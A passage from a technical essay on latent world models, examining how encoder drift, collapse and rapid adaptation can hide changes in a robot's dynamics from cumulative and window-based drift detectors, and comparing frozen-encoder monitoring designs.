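| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
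| 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.54 |

An agent that copes well with the fault should produce a positive average. With reversed controls, an agent to the right of the centre has to choose +1 to get back, so a and x have the same sign. An agent that returns to the centre from several units out can therefore produce the last row, in which the encoder has changed sign despite the stop-gradient. An agent that keeps acting as it did before the fault chooses −1 on the right and moves farther away, so a·x becomes increasingly negative. Once r m falls below −1, training makes the error grow.

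The right-hand column suggests that a fast predictor is the better protection. Practitioners already do something close to this, though mostly for other reasons. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) adapt a world model while a planner is using it, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the encoder and 0.0005 for the predictor. On the line, that ratio (r = 0.02) leaves w at 0.96 even with gradients through both branches. They use a stop-gradient by default, but planning worked about as well when they removed it. They suggest that small updates to a few layers already limit collapse, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the line.

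### Which changes an encoder can hide

The line is a special case of a condition that applies to any deterministic world. Let T be the old rule, so that action a takes the world from x to T(x, a), and let T' be the new one. Before the change, the encoder E and predictor f had zero error:

f(E(x), a) = E(T(x, a)) for every x and a

A new encoder E' hides the change from the old predictor if

f(E'(x), a) = E'(T'(x, a)) for every x and a

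One way an encoder can absorb a change is to collapse completely. As in Huang's proof, a constant encoder hides any change of rule if the old predictor maps the encoder's output to itself. The predictor on the line maps no latent to itself while c = 1, so collapse there also required c to change.

Other solutions keep all the information. Suppose the states can swap names, through some one-to-one map S, in such a way that the new rule becomes the old one:

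S(T'(x, a)) = T(S(x), a)

Then the encoder E'(x) = E(S(x)), which renames each state before applying the old encoder, hides the change completely:

f(E'(x), a) = f(E(S(x)), a) = E(T(S(x), a)) = E(S(T'(x, a))) = E'(T'(x, a))

For the reversed controls, S(x) = −x. Conversely, if the old encoder kept every state distinct and the new one uses only latents that the old one used, the new encoder can absorb the change without loss only if the new rule is the old rule with its states relabeled.

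The table applies the condition to several changes, each with a predictor that was perfect beforehand and hasn't changed since.

| Change | Encoder that hides it | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Controls reversed on the line | −x | None |
| Each step twice as long | x/2 | None, but the latent is half the size |
| Two motors swapped on the plane | (y, x) | None |
| All commands turned by 60° on the plane | Coordinates turned back by 60° | None |
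| Circular track lengthened from 4 positions to 8 | Position on a track of 4 | Which half of the track the agent is on |
| Circular track shortened from 8 positions to 4 | None exists | |
| Motor dead, x' = x | None exists | |
| Steady push, x' = x + a + 0.5 | None exists | |

Training an encoder cannot always absorb a change, as the steady push shows. Under the push, an action of +1 moves the agent by 1.5 and an action of −1 moves it by −0.5, so three steps left and one step right return it to where it started. The old predictor forecasts a latent two units lower than the starting one. But the observation is the same as at the start, so an encoder that receives only the current observation must produce the same latent and cannot match the forecast.

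A wall can have the same effect. Suppose the line ends at 0 and the agent can't go farther left. After the reversal, +1 does nothing at the wall, whereas under the old rule +1 moved the agent from every position. The encoder would need to map the wall to a latent where the predictor predicts no movement for +1, and no such latent exists. If the line has a wall at each end, the mirror image works again because it swaps the two walls. Painting a picture on one of them doesn't change this, since an encoder can in principle give any picture any latent. A wall that the agent never touches has no effect, because the latents only have to fit the predictor in places the agent visits.

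Some of the faults that researchers test fail the condition for a similar reason. Two of the eight changes in *JEPA-TTT* rotate each movement by an angle that varies across the room, up to 75 degrees. Going right and then up no longer ends in the same place as going up and then right. The old rule predicts the same latent for both, so an encoder could hide the change only by giving different places the same latent.

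When an encoder cannot absorb a change completely, it may still absorb part of it. With the steady push, c = 1 and equally frequent left and right actions, the error is (1 − w)² + 0.25w², which falls from 0.25 at w = 1 to 0.2 at w = 0.8. An encoder that shrinks its latents by a fifth therefore removes a fifth of the error without learning anything about the push.

A change can also alter which features the encoder keeps. In their work on predictive closure, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs on artificial image sequences with two groups of features and a latent too small for both. Strengthening one predictive connection within a group could improve how well the latent represented that group and worsen how well it represented the other, even though the other group was unchanged. They trained separate models on each kind of sequence, so no model's data changed during training. If the result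 carries over to changes during training, a fault that makes one part of the world more regular could cause the encoder to drop an unrelated part from the latent.

### A mirrored sensor gives the same data

The data don't support calling absorption a mistake. Suppose the controls are fine but someone has mounted the position sensor backwards, so that it reads o = −x. An action of +1 moves the agent to the right and lowers the reading by one, so o' = o − a. Reversed controls with a normal sensor produce the same record of observations, actions and next observations. The two faults differ only at the moment of the switch, when reversing the sensor at position 5 makes the reading jump from 5 to −5.

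If the sensor is backwards, w = −1 is the right repair because it restores the true position and leaves a correct predictor unchanged. Any loss computed from the later transitions is the same for both repairs, so the learning rates and the agent's habits determine which one occurs.

Some designers want the encoder to absorb a change. In *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) consider agents whose sensors change, for instance from a list of numbers to camera images, while the task stays the same. Their method uses the latent dynamics learned with the old sensors to regularise training with the new ones, which made learning faster and more stable. When only the sensors have changed, fitting a new encoder to the old rule saves the agent from learning the rule again. If the rule itself had changed, the same procedure would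 encourage the encoder to absorb that change too.

The two repairs are no longer equivalent when something else depends on the latents. Suppose the agent earns a reward at position 5, and a small network trained before the fault predicts the reward from the latent, with its peak at latent 5. After absorption, the encoder maps position −5 to latent 5. The planner picks the action +1 to raise the latent, and the model forecasts every step correctly, but the agent moves left to −5, where the old reward network predicts the maximum reward.

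A goal stored as an image works better if the current encoder re-encodes it. The image of position 5 now has latent −5, so the planner chooses −1, and the reversed controls move the agent to position 5. Whether absorption harms behaviour therefore depends on what the designer stored and when.

*JEPA-TTT* plans with a reward network fitted before the change, which is partly why it freezes the encoder. Freezing keeps the targets stable and means that any improvement in planning must come from better forecasts rather than from a change in how the planner values states.

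### Error that falls through the predictor

A falling error can also be misleading when the encoder hasn't changed. Suppose the predictor on the line has a third adjustable number, β, which it adds to every forecast. The controls reverse while the agent is heading right, so for a while it takes only the action +1, and each forecast is 2 too high. Setting β = −2 brings the error to zero for that action but leaves c at 1. If the agent then tries −1, the model forecasts a move of −3, the agent moves by +1, and the squared error is 16, four times what it was before the correction.

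Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, looked for corrections of this kind in AdaJEPA. After each short burst of actions, AdaJEPA takes one gradient step on the last layers of the encoder and predictor, using the five most recent transitions, and then plans again. It restores the original weights at the end of the episode. In the example episodes that Wang and colleagues show, AdaJEPA's latent prediction error is lower than the unadapted model's. On a task of pushing blocks to a target, AdaJEPA nearly doubled the success rate for unseen block shapes.

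Niu and colleagues stopped the simulator at many points in the same pushing task and tried nine different bursts of actions from each. This let them split the forecast error into two parts. The *offset* is the average error over the nine bursts, so it is common to all actions. The *action-dependent* part is the rest, and it measures how well the model predicts the differences between the actions' outcomes. On the line, a steady push of 0.5 produces only offset because both forecasts miss by the same amount, while reversed controls produce only action-dependent error because one forecast is 2 too high and the other 2 too low.

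On an unseen bar-shaped block, they measured each part's energy (its squared size) relative to the model without adaptation:

| Model | Offset | Action-dependent part |
|---|---|---|
| AdaJEPA, in its own latents | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| AdaJEPA, in the original encoder's latents | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| AdaJEPA with only the predictor adapting | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Separate adapter trained on 100 earlier episodes | 0.42 | 0.82 |

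AdaJEPA removed more than half of the offset but barely changed the rest of the error. The offset made up 79% of the original error here, so total error fell by about 44%, although the model had learned very little about what its actions do.

In the second row, the improvement shrinks only slightly, from about 44% to 41%, when measured in the original latents. If the encoder had absorbed the change by making its latents easier to predict, the improvement should have mostly vanished. A version that leaves the encoder unchanged does nearly as well, so in this experiment, at least, almost all of the improvement came from the predictor.

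The correction was still useful. The planner chooses the actions whose forecast outcomes are closest to the goal, so an error common to all forecasts makes the agent aim at the wrong spot. Niu and colleagues extracted the shift common to all forecasts from the version that adapts only the predictor. Adding just that shift to the original model recovered 91% of the gain in planning success, and subtracting it from the adapted model's forecasts eliminated the gain. An operator who saw the error fall and performance recover would have had good reason to believe that the model had learned the new conditions.

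These figures are for a new block shape, which doesn't change how the controls work, so they don't show what AdaJEPA does after a reversal. *JEPA-TTT* includes a harder test, with eight changes to how actions affect the world. On a planning score from 0 to 1, the model without adaptation averaged 0.267 and AdaJEPA averaged 0.297. A small gain would be expected from a method that mostly corrects offsets, though JEPA-TTT's planner used a reward network instead of AdaJEPA's usual goal images.

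In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) study a robot that pushes a box to a target. A weight hidden in the box moves its centre of mass to one side, which changes how the box turns but not how it looks, and success falls to zero. They keep the world model frozen, including its encoder, and train small correction networks on three episodes with the weighted box. As a control, they train an identical set of networks on three episodes with the ordinary box.

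On held-out episodes, corrections trained on the ordinary box reduced error by 95% as much as those trained on the weighted box for the side camera, and 72% as much for the wrist camera. The ordinary-box corrections could not have learned anything about the hidden weight, so most of the fall in error came from correcting a general mismatch unrelated to the change. But when the robot handled the weighted box, it succeeded in 6% of attempts with these corrections, compared with 72% with those trained on the weighted box. Learning about the weight was therefore essential for control, even though it accounted for little of the fall in error.

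### When the fall does reflect learning

A falling error can still reflect real learning. *JEPA-TTT* freezes the image encoder and trains the predictor over 500 episodes without resetting it. After the eight changes, five-step forecast error fell by 83% on average (range 45% to 99%). The frozen encoder couldn't have contributed to this drop. The average planning score on held-out episodes also rose, to 0.678 at its best, so the predictors had evidently learned a good deal about the new rules.

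How much the prediction error falls is a poor guide to how much the agent's planning improves. In one block-pushing task, the agent's commands were rotated by 90 degrees. The error fell by 89% and the planning score rose from 0.08 to 0.49. In another, the block moved at 90 degrees to its usual direction on contact. The error fell by only 45%, but the score rose further, from 0.13 to 0.62.

The amount and variety of experience probably explain much of the difference from AdaJEPA. In the experiments of Niu and colleagues, each episode contained at most 20 bursts of actions, with only one tried from each state, so the model had little chance to learn what other actions would have done. A small adapter trained across episodes reduced the action-dependent error on the bar-shaped block by only 1% after 10 episodes, but by 18% after 100. With training fixed at 200 steps, this error was 23% lower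 with data from 100 episodes than with data from one. Their own method, sft-JEPA, therefore combines a fast learner, which tracks the offset and resets after each episode, with a slow learner, which accumulates whatever recurs across episodes.

### Trainable and frozen encoders after a change of rule

A direct test of absorption would change the rule that links actions to outcomes, then continue training two copies of a model on latent prediction alone, one with its encoder frozen and one with its encoder trainable. It would then check whether the trainable encoder had changed how it represents the world. No published experiment seems to have done this, though several come close.

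*JEPA-TTT* compares two versions of AdaJEPA after its eight changes. The average planning score was 0.2972 with the encoder's last layer trainable and 0.2989 with the encoder frozen, which is almost no difference. But AdaJEPA's encoder learns slowly and resets after every episode, so it had little opportunity to absorb the changes. The comparison also covers only planning scores, not errors or latents.

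Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison across different kinds of change. With new block shapes, freezing the encoder made little difference. With altered images and new maze layouts, adapting only the predictor was less effective, presumably because some of the error came from the encoder. They also trained a decoder on the original latents and used it to turn the adapted model's predictions into images. A red block came out grey, its colour in training, and a square came out as one of the training shapes. The encoder may be representing new objects as ones it was trained on, but the images are weak evidence of this because a decoder trained only on grey blocks would tend to produce grey ones whatever the encoder did.

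In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) train a robot's world model in simulation and then adapt it to real surfaces and objects, including a slope covered in Teflon. Normally they freeze the encoder and the networks that estimate reward and value, and train only the predictor. On one walk over the slope, this cut the latent error from 0.076 to 0.019, and the model began to predict the robot's foot slipping. When they let the encoder train as well, the robot lost all of its performance. They attribute the loss to the frozen reward and value networks receiving latents unlike any they had trained on.

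This shows that an encoder can move far enough after a change in dynamics to ruin everything that depends on it, but not that the encoder absorbed the change. A mirrored latent would resemble those the reward network was trained on but have the wrong meaning. The explanation given is instead that the latents were unlike those seen in training, which ordinary drift or collapse could also cause. The prediction error of the model with the trainable encoder would help distinguish these causes, but the comparison reports only performance.

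*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the example on the line, because some of its tests reverse the agent's actions. The researchers compared adapting models with the encoder and decoder frozen against letting the whole model train. Both eventually overfitted the small set of new data, but the fully trainable models overfitted sooner. The researchers' own method freezes the whole world model and learns a correction to its forecasts. With about 17 minutes of driving data, it was the only method tested that got a small physical robot around a track with the robot's controls reversed.

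The fully trainable models in that comparison also had to reconstruct images and predict rewards. If the encoder had mirrored its latents, the decoder would have produced mirrored images, raising the reconstruction loss until the decoder adapted. A model trained only to predict its own latents has no such constraint. The published adaptation methods closest to this case use encoders that are frozen, or that change very slowly and are reset often. An agent that trains its encoder and predictor at similar rates for months, with no other objective tied to the latents, has neither safeguard. Nobody has yet measured how its encoder changes when the controls reverse.

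## When adaptation outruns detection

A change can go unnoticed because the encoder changes how it represents the world, or because the model correctly learns the new rule. Learning the rule also brings the model's error back to normal, and if this happens fast enough, alarms that add up error over many steps may never go off. Operators use these alarms because any single error is a noisy measurement.

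### The cumulative-sum detector

The standard alarm of this kind is the *cumulative-sum detector* (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. At each step it updates a running sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − b − k)

Here eₜ is the latest error, b is the average baseline error, and k is the *slack*, an allowance for increases too small to matter. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold h. The sum stays near zero before a change because eₜ − b − k is negative on average, and it climbs after a lasting change because that term becomes positive on average.

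*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with measurements whose standard deviation is 1 and whose average rises by 0.1 at step 500. The rise is too small to see in a plot of the measurements. The paper's version of CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better the changed distribution explains each measurement than the original one. With a threshold of 2, it detected the rise after 60 steps. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker after the change, but it gave a false alarm at step 112.

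A slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, provided the change lasts. A reversed control may well be permanent, but the alarm tracks the model's error, which can be temporary if the model keeps learning.

### The sum after a reversal

Take the agent on the line, with w = c = 1, and a CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 12. The world has no noise, so b and k can both be zero. The controls reverse, and the model trains once per step with gradients through both branches and a learning rate of 0.05 for each number. Every update lowers w and c by 0.1(w + c), so their sum shrinks to 0.8 of its value and the error to 0.64 of its value:

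4, 2.56, 1.64, 1.05, 0.67, …

These errors add up to 4/(1 − 0.64) = 11.1, so the sum never reaches 12 and the alarm never goes off. A saved model that no longer trains has an error of 4 at every step, so its sum reaches 12 on the third step.

With equal learning rates, this training ends in collapse. But the errors depend only on the sum of the two learning rates, so a model with a frozen encoder and a predictor learning rate of 0.1 produces the same errors while learning the new rule perfectly. If that sum is R, then

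total error = 4 / (1 − (1 − 2R)²) = 1 / (R(1 − R))

| Sum of learning rates | Total error | Step on which the sum reaches 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (saved model) | No limit | 3 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 21.1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | Never |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | Never |

More updates per step have a similar effect. At R = 0.1, ten updates between observations instead of one would reduce the total to 4.05, barely more than the first error alone.

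Slack reduces the sum further. With k = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the sum peaks at 7.4 on the fifth step and returns to zero by the 23rd, so an operator checking it later would find nothing unusual.

### *The Blind Spot Paradox*

In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied this race between adaptation and detection in classifiers. A classifier predicts a label for each new example and then receives the true label, so each error is either 0 or 1. Because the labels come from outside the model, this setting has no equivalent of encoder drift, and a falling error means the classifier has learned to label the new data.

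Their main classifier was an *adaptive random forest*, a group of ten decision trees that vote. The forest adapts in two ways. Each tree updates the predictions stored in its leaves as new examples arrive. When a tree's own change detector finds a change, the forest also replaces that tree with a newer one it has been training in the background. A separate monitor adds up the forest's errors to alert a human operator.

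To find out which adaptation removed the error, Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams from the moment of the change with parts of the adaptation switched off. Leaf updates accounted for 98.6% of the excess error removed, and the first tree swap for only 0.71%. The swaps still affected detection. In one setting, with a CUSUM threshold of 50, the monitor detected none of 100 changes when the forest adapted fully, 18 when it could make only the first swap, and 49 when it could make none. In many runs the cumulative sum was presumably close to the threshold, so removing a little more error was enough to prevent an alarm.

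They then simulated 1,080 financial time series, each with one change in its behaviour. The Page-Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, detected 932 of the changes when the classifier was a single decision tree that could not replace itself, and none when it was the adaptive forest. EDDM, another cumulative detector, detected 882 with the single tree and none with the forest. The Page-Hinkley test also detected none with a different adaptive ensemble. Many of the detections returned when the forest's internal detectors ran only once every 32 steps, because slower adaptation gave the cumulative sum time to grow.

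The paradox of the title concerns the size of the change. In another set of simulations, Minato and colleagues varied how far the error rate jumped before the forest had adapted at all, up to a rise of 0.50. With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM monitor performed best on changes of middling size:

| Immediate rise in error rate | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | All |
| About 0.33 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 96% |

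The detector missed small changes because they produced little error, and it missed the largest because the forest adapted to them so quickly. The sum's peak averaged about 5 for a rise of 0.03, 33 for rises between 0.19 and 0.25, and 19 for a rise of 0.50. For rises above 0.10, doubling the rise cut the typical time to the first tree swap by a factor of about 3.4. If the rest of the recovery speeds up at a similar rate, doubling the rise reduces the total error, because the error is higher but lasts for much less time.

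Many standard benchmarks would not have revealed this. In SEA, a widely used one, the error rate never jumps by more than 0.21.

### A bound on the chance of an alarm

Minato and colleagues also proved a limit on how often such an alarm can succeed. Suppose a change raises the error rate by Δ for W steps, after which the model has recovered. Each of those steps adds μ = Δ − k to the sum on average. If the sum starts at s₀ and the threshold h is higher than s₀ + μW, then

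P(alarm within the W steps) ≤ W · exp(−2(h − s₀ − μW)² / W)

The bracket is the gap between the threshold and the expected sum by the time the model recovers. Only random variation can close this gap, and this becomes very unlikely as the gap widens. The proof limits the chance of closing the gap from any one starting step using the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of bounded random quantities strays from its average. The sum can fall to zero and restart at any of the W steps, so the bound has a factor of W in front.

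For example, if the error rate rises by 0.5 for 50 steps, with a slack of 0.01 and a sum that starts at zero, the expected sum is 24.5. The chance of an alarm is then below one in a billion with a threshold of 50, and at most 3.4% with a threshold of 38. With a threshold of 25, the formula gives an upper bound greater than 1, which doesn't limit the chance of an alarm.

The bound applies only until the model recovers. If the monitor runs long enough afterwards, random errors will push the sum over any threshold, but an alarm at that point gives no information about whether or when the world changed.

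### Lowering the threshold

On the line, a threshold of 8 would have been enough, since the first three errors add up to 8.2. But when there is noise, a lower threshold causes more false alarms. Minato and colleagues found that a threshold of 8 reliably detected rises above 0.15, but false alarms became too frequent to be acceptable once the stream had errors in normal operation.

They therefore looked for a threshold low enough for the sum to reach it after every change of interest, but high enough to keep false alarms within a set limit. A threshold of about 22 met both conditions for rises between 0.20 and 0.40, but no threshold did for rises below 0.12. Extending the 0.20–0.40 range to 0.50 usually left no acceptable threshold either, because the sum stayed too small after the largest changes.

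On a real data stream with a substantial normal error rate, the monitor instead raised too many alarms. For a single change, it raised 86 when paired with the adaptive forest and seven when paired with the single tree. Noise had led the forest to swap in briefly trained trees, and their mistakes set off the alarm.

An alarm with a shorter memory is another option. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, ask which test is most likely to detect a change within a fixed number of observations. If the limit is one observation, the best test uses only the latest observation. If the limit is two, the best test combines only the latest two, with a threshold that depends on how strong the recent evidence is. They compared these tests with CUSUM on data whose average shifts by one standard deviation, with false alarms about once in 100 observations. The two-observation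 test had a 19% chance of detecting the change in time, the single-observation test 18%, and CUSUM 10%, when the change began at the least favourable time for each test. A short memory therefore helps with brief changes, but in this example all three tests missed most of them.

In another of their examples, similar to the line, each observation can add at most 1.6 to the CUSUM statistic, so two can add at most 3.2. If the statistic starts at zero and the threshold is higher than 3.2, CUSUM can't detect the change within two observations.

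### Window-based detectors

A *window-based detector* compares recent errors with earlier ones and signals a change when the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. ADWIN, a common example, splits a window of recent errors into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. KSWIN compares the whole distribution of errors in each part.

Such a detector needs the error to be high for part of a window, even if the total is small. On the line, the first three errors after the reversal average 2.7, while those before it were all zero. A detector that compares three-step averages and goes off at a difference of 1 would catch the reversal. With a window of 20 steps, the average never exceeds 0.56, and the same detector would miss it. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows can be more accurate but may miss rapid changes, while small ones may miss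 gradual changes.

On the simulated financial series, window-based detectors mostly avoided this problem. With the adaptive forest, on which the Page-Hinkley test had failed completely, ADWIN detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes and KSWIN detected all of them. But these series were unusually easy because the classifiers made no errors before the change. On artificial error sequences with a nonzero baseline error rate, KSWIN raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 steps and detected only 71% of changes, compared with 89% for ADWIN and 93% for CUSUM.

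How often the detector runs also matters. In the River software library, ADWIN tests for change every 32 steps by default. The external ADWIN missed more than half of the largest changes when it kept this default while the forest's internal detectors ran at every step. It missed fewer than 5% of strong changes when it also ran at every step.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports a less favourable result for ADWIN with a linear classifier that took a gradient step after every example. ADWIN was used to trigger a full retraining whenever it detected a change. It did so about once per run on average, and never in one set of 27 runs with gradual changes. Dasari attributes this to the constant updates keeping the error too stable for ADWIN to find a difference. That can't be the whole explanation, since ADWIN also missed many changes when the classifier did not update between retrainings.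 The result still suggests that the problem is not limited to trees and that using a window does not always prevent it.

### Using a model that does not adapt

Changes also become detectable again if the error comes from a model that adapts little or not at all. Minato and colleagues replaced the adaptive forest with a forest of similar trees that had no internal detectors and made no swaps. On the financial series, the Page-Hinkley test then detected 913 of the 1,080 changes. In the simulations that varied the size of the change, it detected every change that raised the error rate by 0.25 or more.

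After the most severe change, the non-adapting forest labelled about 74.5% of examples correctly, while the adaptive forest recovered to about 98.5%. The 24-point loss arose because the non-adapting forest made the predictions as well as monitoring for change. An operator would avoid this loss by using a saved model only for monitoring and the live model for predictions.

In another arrangement, which Minato and colleagues propose but have not tested, the external monitor decides when the forest may swap trees. Since leaf updates remove nearly all of the error, the forest would also have to postpone or slow them until the monitor raises an alarm, and it would make more mistakes in the meantime.

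Some operators don't need an alarm for a change that the model has handled. In Dasari's experiments, the classifier that updated after every example was about as accurate without full retraining as with it, so the missed detections did little harm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm designed for such operators. It goes off when an adapting classifier's average loss since deployment has risen above its original level by more than a set tolerance. If adaptation succeeds, the alarm should stay silent. An operator who needs to know that someone has swapped the wires of two motors, even if the robot has adapted, needs a different alarm.

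### From classification errors to latent error

Minato and colleagues tested tree ensembles with errors of 0 or 1 and left gradient-trained networks to future work. But some of their reasoning applies to latent prediction error without new evidence. A CUSUM statistic that starts at zero cannot exceed the total error above b + k, whatever the type of error or the reason it falls. Learning, absorption and collapse can all keep that total below the threshold.

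Adaptation has to be nearly complete to outrun detection. In Niu and colleagues' block-pushing experiments, AdaJEPA removed about 44% of the error on an unfamiliar block. If the remaining 56% stays above the baseline plus the slack, the sum keeps growing and eventually triggers the alarm.

The bound assumes that errors lie between 0 and 1. If they lie between 0 and a larger number B, the exponent has to be divided by B². Squared latent error usually has no upper limit. If the model scales its latents to length 1, as BYOL-Explore does, the squared error can't exceed 4, but the exponent is then 16 times smaller, which makes the bound much weaker. The proof also assumes that the average error stays the same throughout the W steps, regardless of what came before, but a robot's errors tend to depend on where it is and what it has just done.

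Ready-made drift detectors may not transfer to latent error either. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) used a neural network to forecast the workload of cloud servers, so its errors were continuous. ADWIN and DDM, a detector designed for classification errors, never went off under any of the four kinds of drift tested, even on a dataset where a sudden change roughly quadrupled the error. Page-Hinkley went off between zero and five times per test. Adaptation had not removed the error in these runs, because the network updated only when a detector went off. A simpler rule, which compared the average of the last 20 errors with the average on validation data, went off dozens of times. An alarm for latent error therefore needs to be calibrated on the errors of the model it monitors.

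Whether larger changes would also be harder to detect in latent error is an open question. On the line, they are not. Suppose the agent moves m units per step instead of one. The first error after a reversal is then 4m², but the gradients also grow by a factor of m², so the model learns faster. With R = 0.1, the results are:

| Units per step | First error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10.3 |
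| 1 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16.7 |

The first error grows 16-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the total grows by only about 60%. Larger changes therefore add little to the sum that an alarm accumulates, whereas with the forest they reduced it. A deep network could behave either way.

With latent error, missing one change can also prevent a monitor from detecting later ones. On the line, a missed reversal can end in collapse, which hides every later change to the controls. Classification error doesn't have this problem because its labels come from outside the model, so a later change still produces errors even if the monitor missed an earlier one.

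In the most direct test in a latent world model, an alarm detected the change while the model was still training. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3, an agent that learns a latent world model, to make a simulated figure walk, then doubled gravity while training continued. A CUSUM alarm on the model's dynamics loss, which measures the distance between the latents it predicts and those it computes after seeing the observation, went off 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in all three runs, with no earlier false alarms. Yang had also tried the one-step latent surprise on new observations, which is closer to the error discussed here, but found it too weak and noisy to trigger an alarm reliably.

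Slow adaptation probably helped detection. DreamerV3 learns from a store of past experience, which held about 150,000 steps recorded under normal gravity, and the agent never recovered its walking performance while it kept that store. Yang's method responds to an alarm by discarding all but the latest 10,000 steps, and the agent then recovers much faster. A second change after that might therefore produce less error for the alarm to add up.

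Yang's alarm also compares each loss with the average and standard deviation of the preceding 100 values, so that ordinary progress in training doesn't set it off. A slow change would shift this baseline along with the loss and could go unnoticed. Detection should be hardest when the agent adapts well by itself, as it did when gravity rose by 50%. However, Yang gives detection times only for doubled gravity.

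A world model that has stopped training cannot adapt to a fault before the detector catches it. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 model that trains until its performance levels off and then only makes forecasts. Its errors stay largely flat in normal operation, so a simple threshold was enough to detect abnormal situations. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) detect distorted controls by adding up evidence over time from a frozen LeWorldModel. Because the model never adapts, evidence of a lasting fault keeps accumulating, and they could predict how reliably their test would detect each of 254 distortions before applying any of them.

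## Monitoring with a frozen encoder

Li and colleagues used a frozen world model, whose weights no longer change. A frozen encoder always maps the same observation to the same latent, so it can't drift, adapt to a change or collapse any further. On the line, w stays at 1. The prediction error may still fall after a change, depending on whether the predictor keeps learning and how the agent behaves.

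### Four designs

In the simplest design, the operator saves the encoder and the predictor together and updates neither. Reversing the controls on the line then raises the error to 4, where it stays until someone repairs them. Although training can't lower a frozen model's error, a change in the agent's behaviour can. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, researchers put socks on the rear wheels of a small self-driving car to make them slip. The car learned to drive slightly slower, which avoided most of the slipping, and its world model's losses soon returned to their earlier level. The model was training again by then, but a frozen model's error would probably have fallen too, because a car that doesn't slip moves much as it did before. Some faults lower the error directly. Li and colleagues point out that a weakened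 motor moves the robot less, so there is less movement for the model to mispredict.

Another option is to freeze the encoder and let the predictor keep learning, as *JEPA-TTT* does. The error then falls as the predictor learns the new rule. On the line, with one update per step, the error stays above 1 for four steps after the reversal at a learning rate of 0.1, and for 35 steps at a rate of 0.01. Because w hasn't changed, a later reversal produces the full error of 4 again.

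The frozen encoder can come from outside the agent. DINO-WM is a world model built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained on about 142 million images. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) explains that DINO-WM trains only its predictor, so it avoids the collapse that can occur when the encoder and predictor train together. An encoder with random weights, like the one Burda and colleagues used, is stable for the same reason. On the line, such an encoder might multiply positions by 0.3. The predictor would learn c = 0.3, and a reversal would give an error of 0.36. That error is small, but the scale never changes, so the operator calibrates the threshold only once. The drawback is that the encoder's features were not chosen for this robot.

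Finally, a live model can control the agent while a saved copy monitors it. This avoids the loss of accuracy that Minato and colleagues saw when their non-adapting forest also had to make the predictions. The operator can also compare the two models' errors. If the saved model's error is high and the live model's is low, something has changed and the live model has somehow adjusted to it.

| Design | What raises the error | What lowers it | How long an alarm lasts |
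|---|---|---|---|
| Saved encoder and saved predictor | A new rule, a new appearance or an unfamiliar state | A repair, or behaviour that avoids the fault | As long as the fault affects what the agent does |
| Frozen encoder, live predictor | A new rule, appearance or state that the predictor hasn't learned yet | A repair, a change in behaviour, or learning by the predictor | Until the predictor catches up |
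| Separately trained or random encoder | Any unexpected change in features that the encoder happens to represent | A repair or a change in behaviour, and learning if the predictor is live | Until a repair if the predictor is saved, and until it catches up if it is live |
| Live model for acting, saved model for monitoring | A new rule, appearance or state, in both models at first | Training lowers only the live model's error | Until a repair in the saved model, and often only briefly in the live one |

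### Adapting without a change in weights

Even a fully frozen model can adapt if it has a memory. Many world models base each forecast on a summary of recent observations and actions, which may contain enough information to infer that a motor has weakened. The prediction error then falls, although no weight has changed.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* describes a monitor that forecasts the joint positions of a robotic crane. One network estimates the crane's motor strengths and payload from the last 64 time steps, and a second network uses that estimate to make the forecast. After a motor weakens, the estimate settles within about 80 steps, or four seconds. If the forecasts used the updated estimate, much of the evidence in the prediction error could disappear just as quickly. The monitor therefore always forecasts with the estimate from normal operation, which made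 the prediction error more sensitive to weakened motors. It treats changes in the current estimate as a separate warning sign.

The test covered 240 runs of a real crane under five human operators. In 160 of them, either something hit the payload or cable, or one motor lost between a quarter and all of its speed. With cameras as the only sensors, AWARE reached an average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the best competing method and 0.17 for random scores. Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct as the threshold varies. AWARE combines both signals, so its result doesn't show how well prediction error would work alone.

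AWARE could infer motor strength because its training data came from simulated cranes with many motor strengths. Training on only one set of motors would not teach a model to do this. The risk is therefore greatest for models trained under varied conditions, which operators would otherwise prefer.

### The crossing test

An operator who keeps a saved model beside a live one can pair either encoder with either predictor. Running all four pairs on the same recent transitions helps show why the live model's error fell. In each pair, the encoder supplies both the predictor's input and its target. On the line with reversed controls, any pair with encoder weight w and predictor weight c has an error of (w + c)². With normal controls, the error is (w − c)².

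The saved model has w = c = 1. The table shows the errors for four possible changes to the live model.

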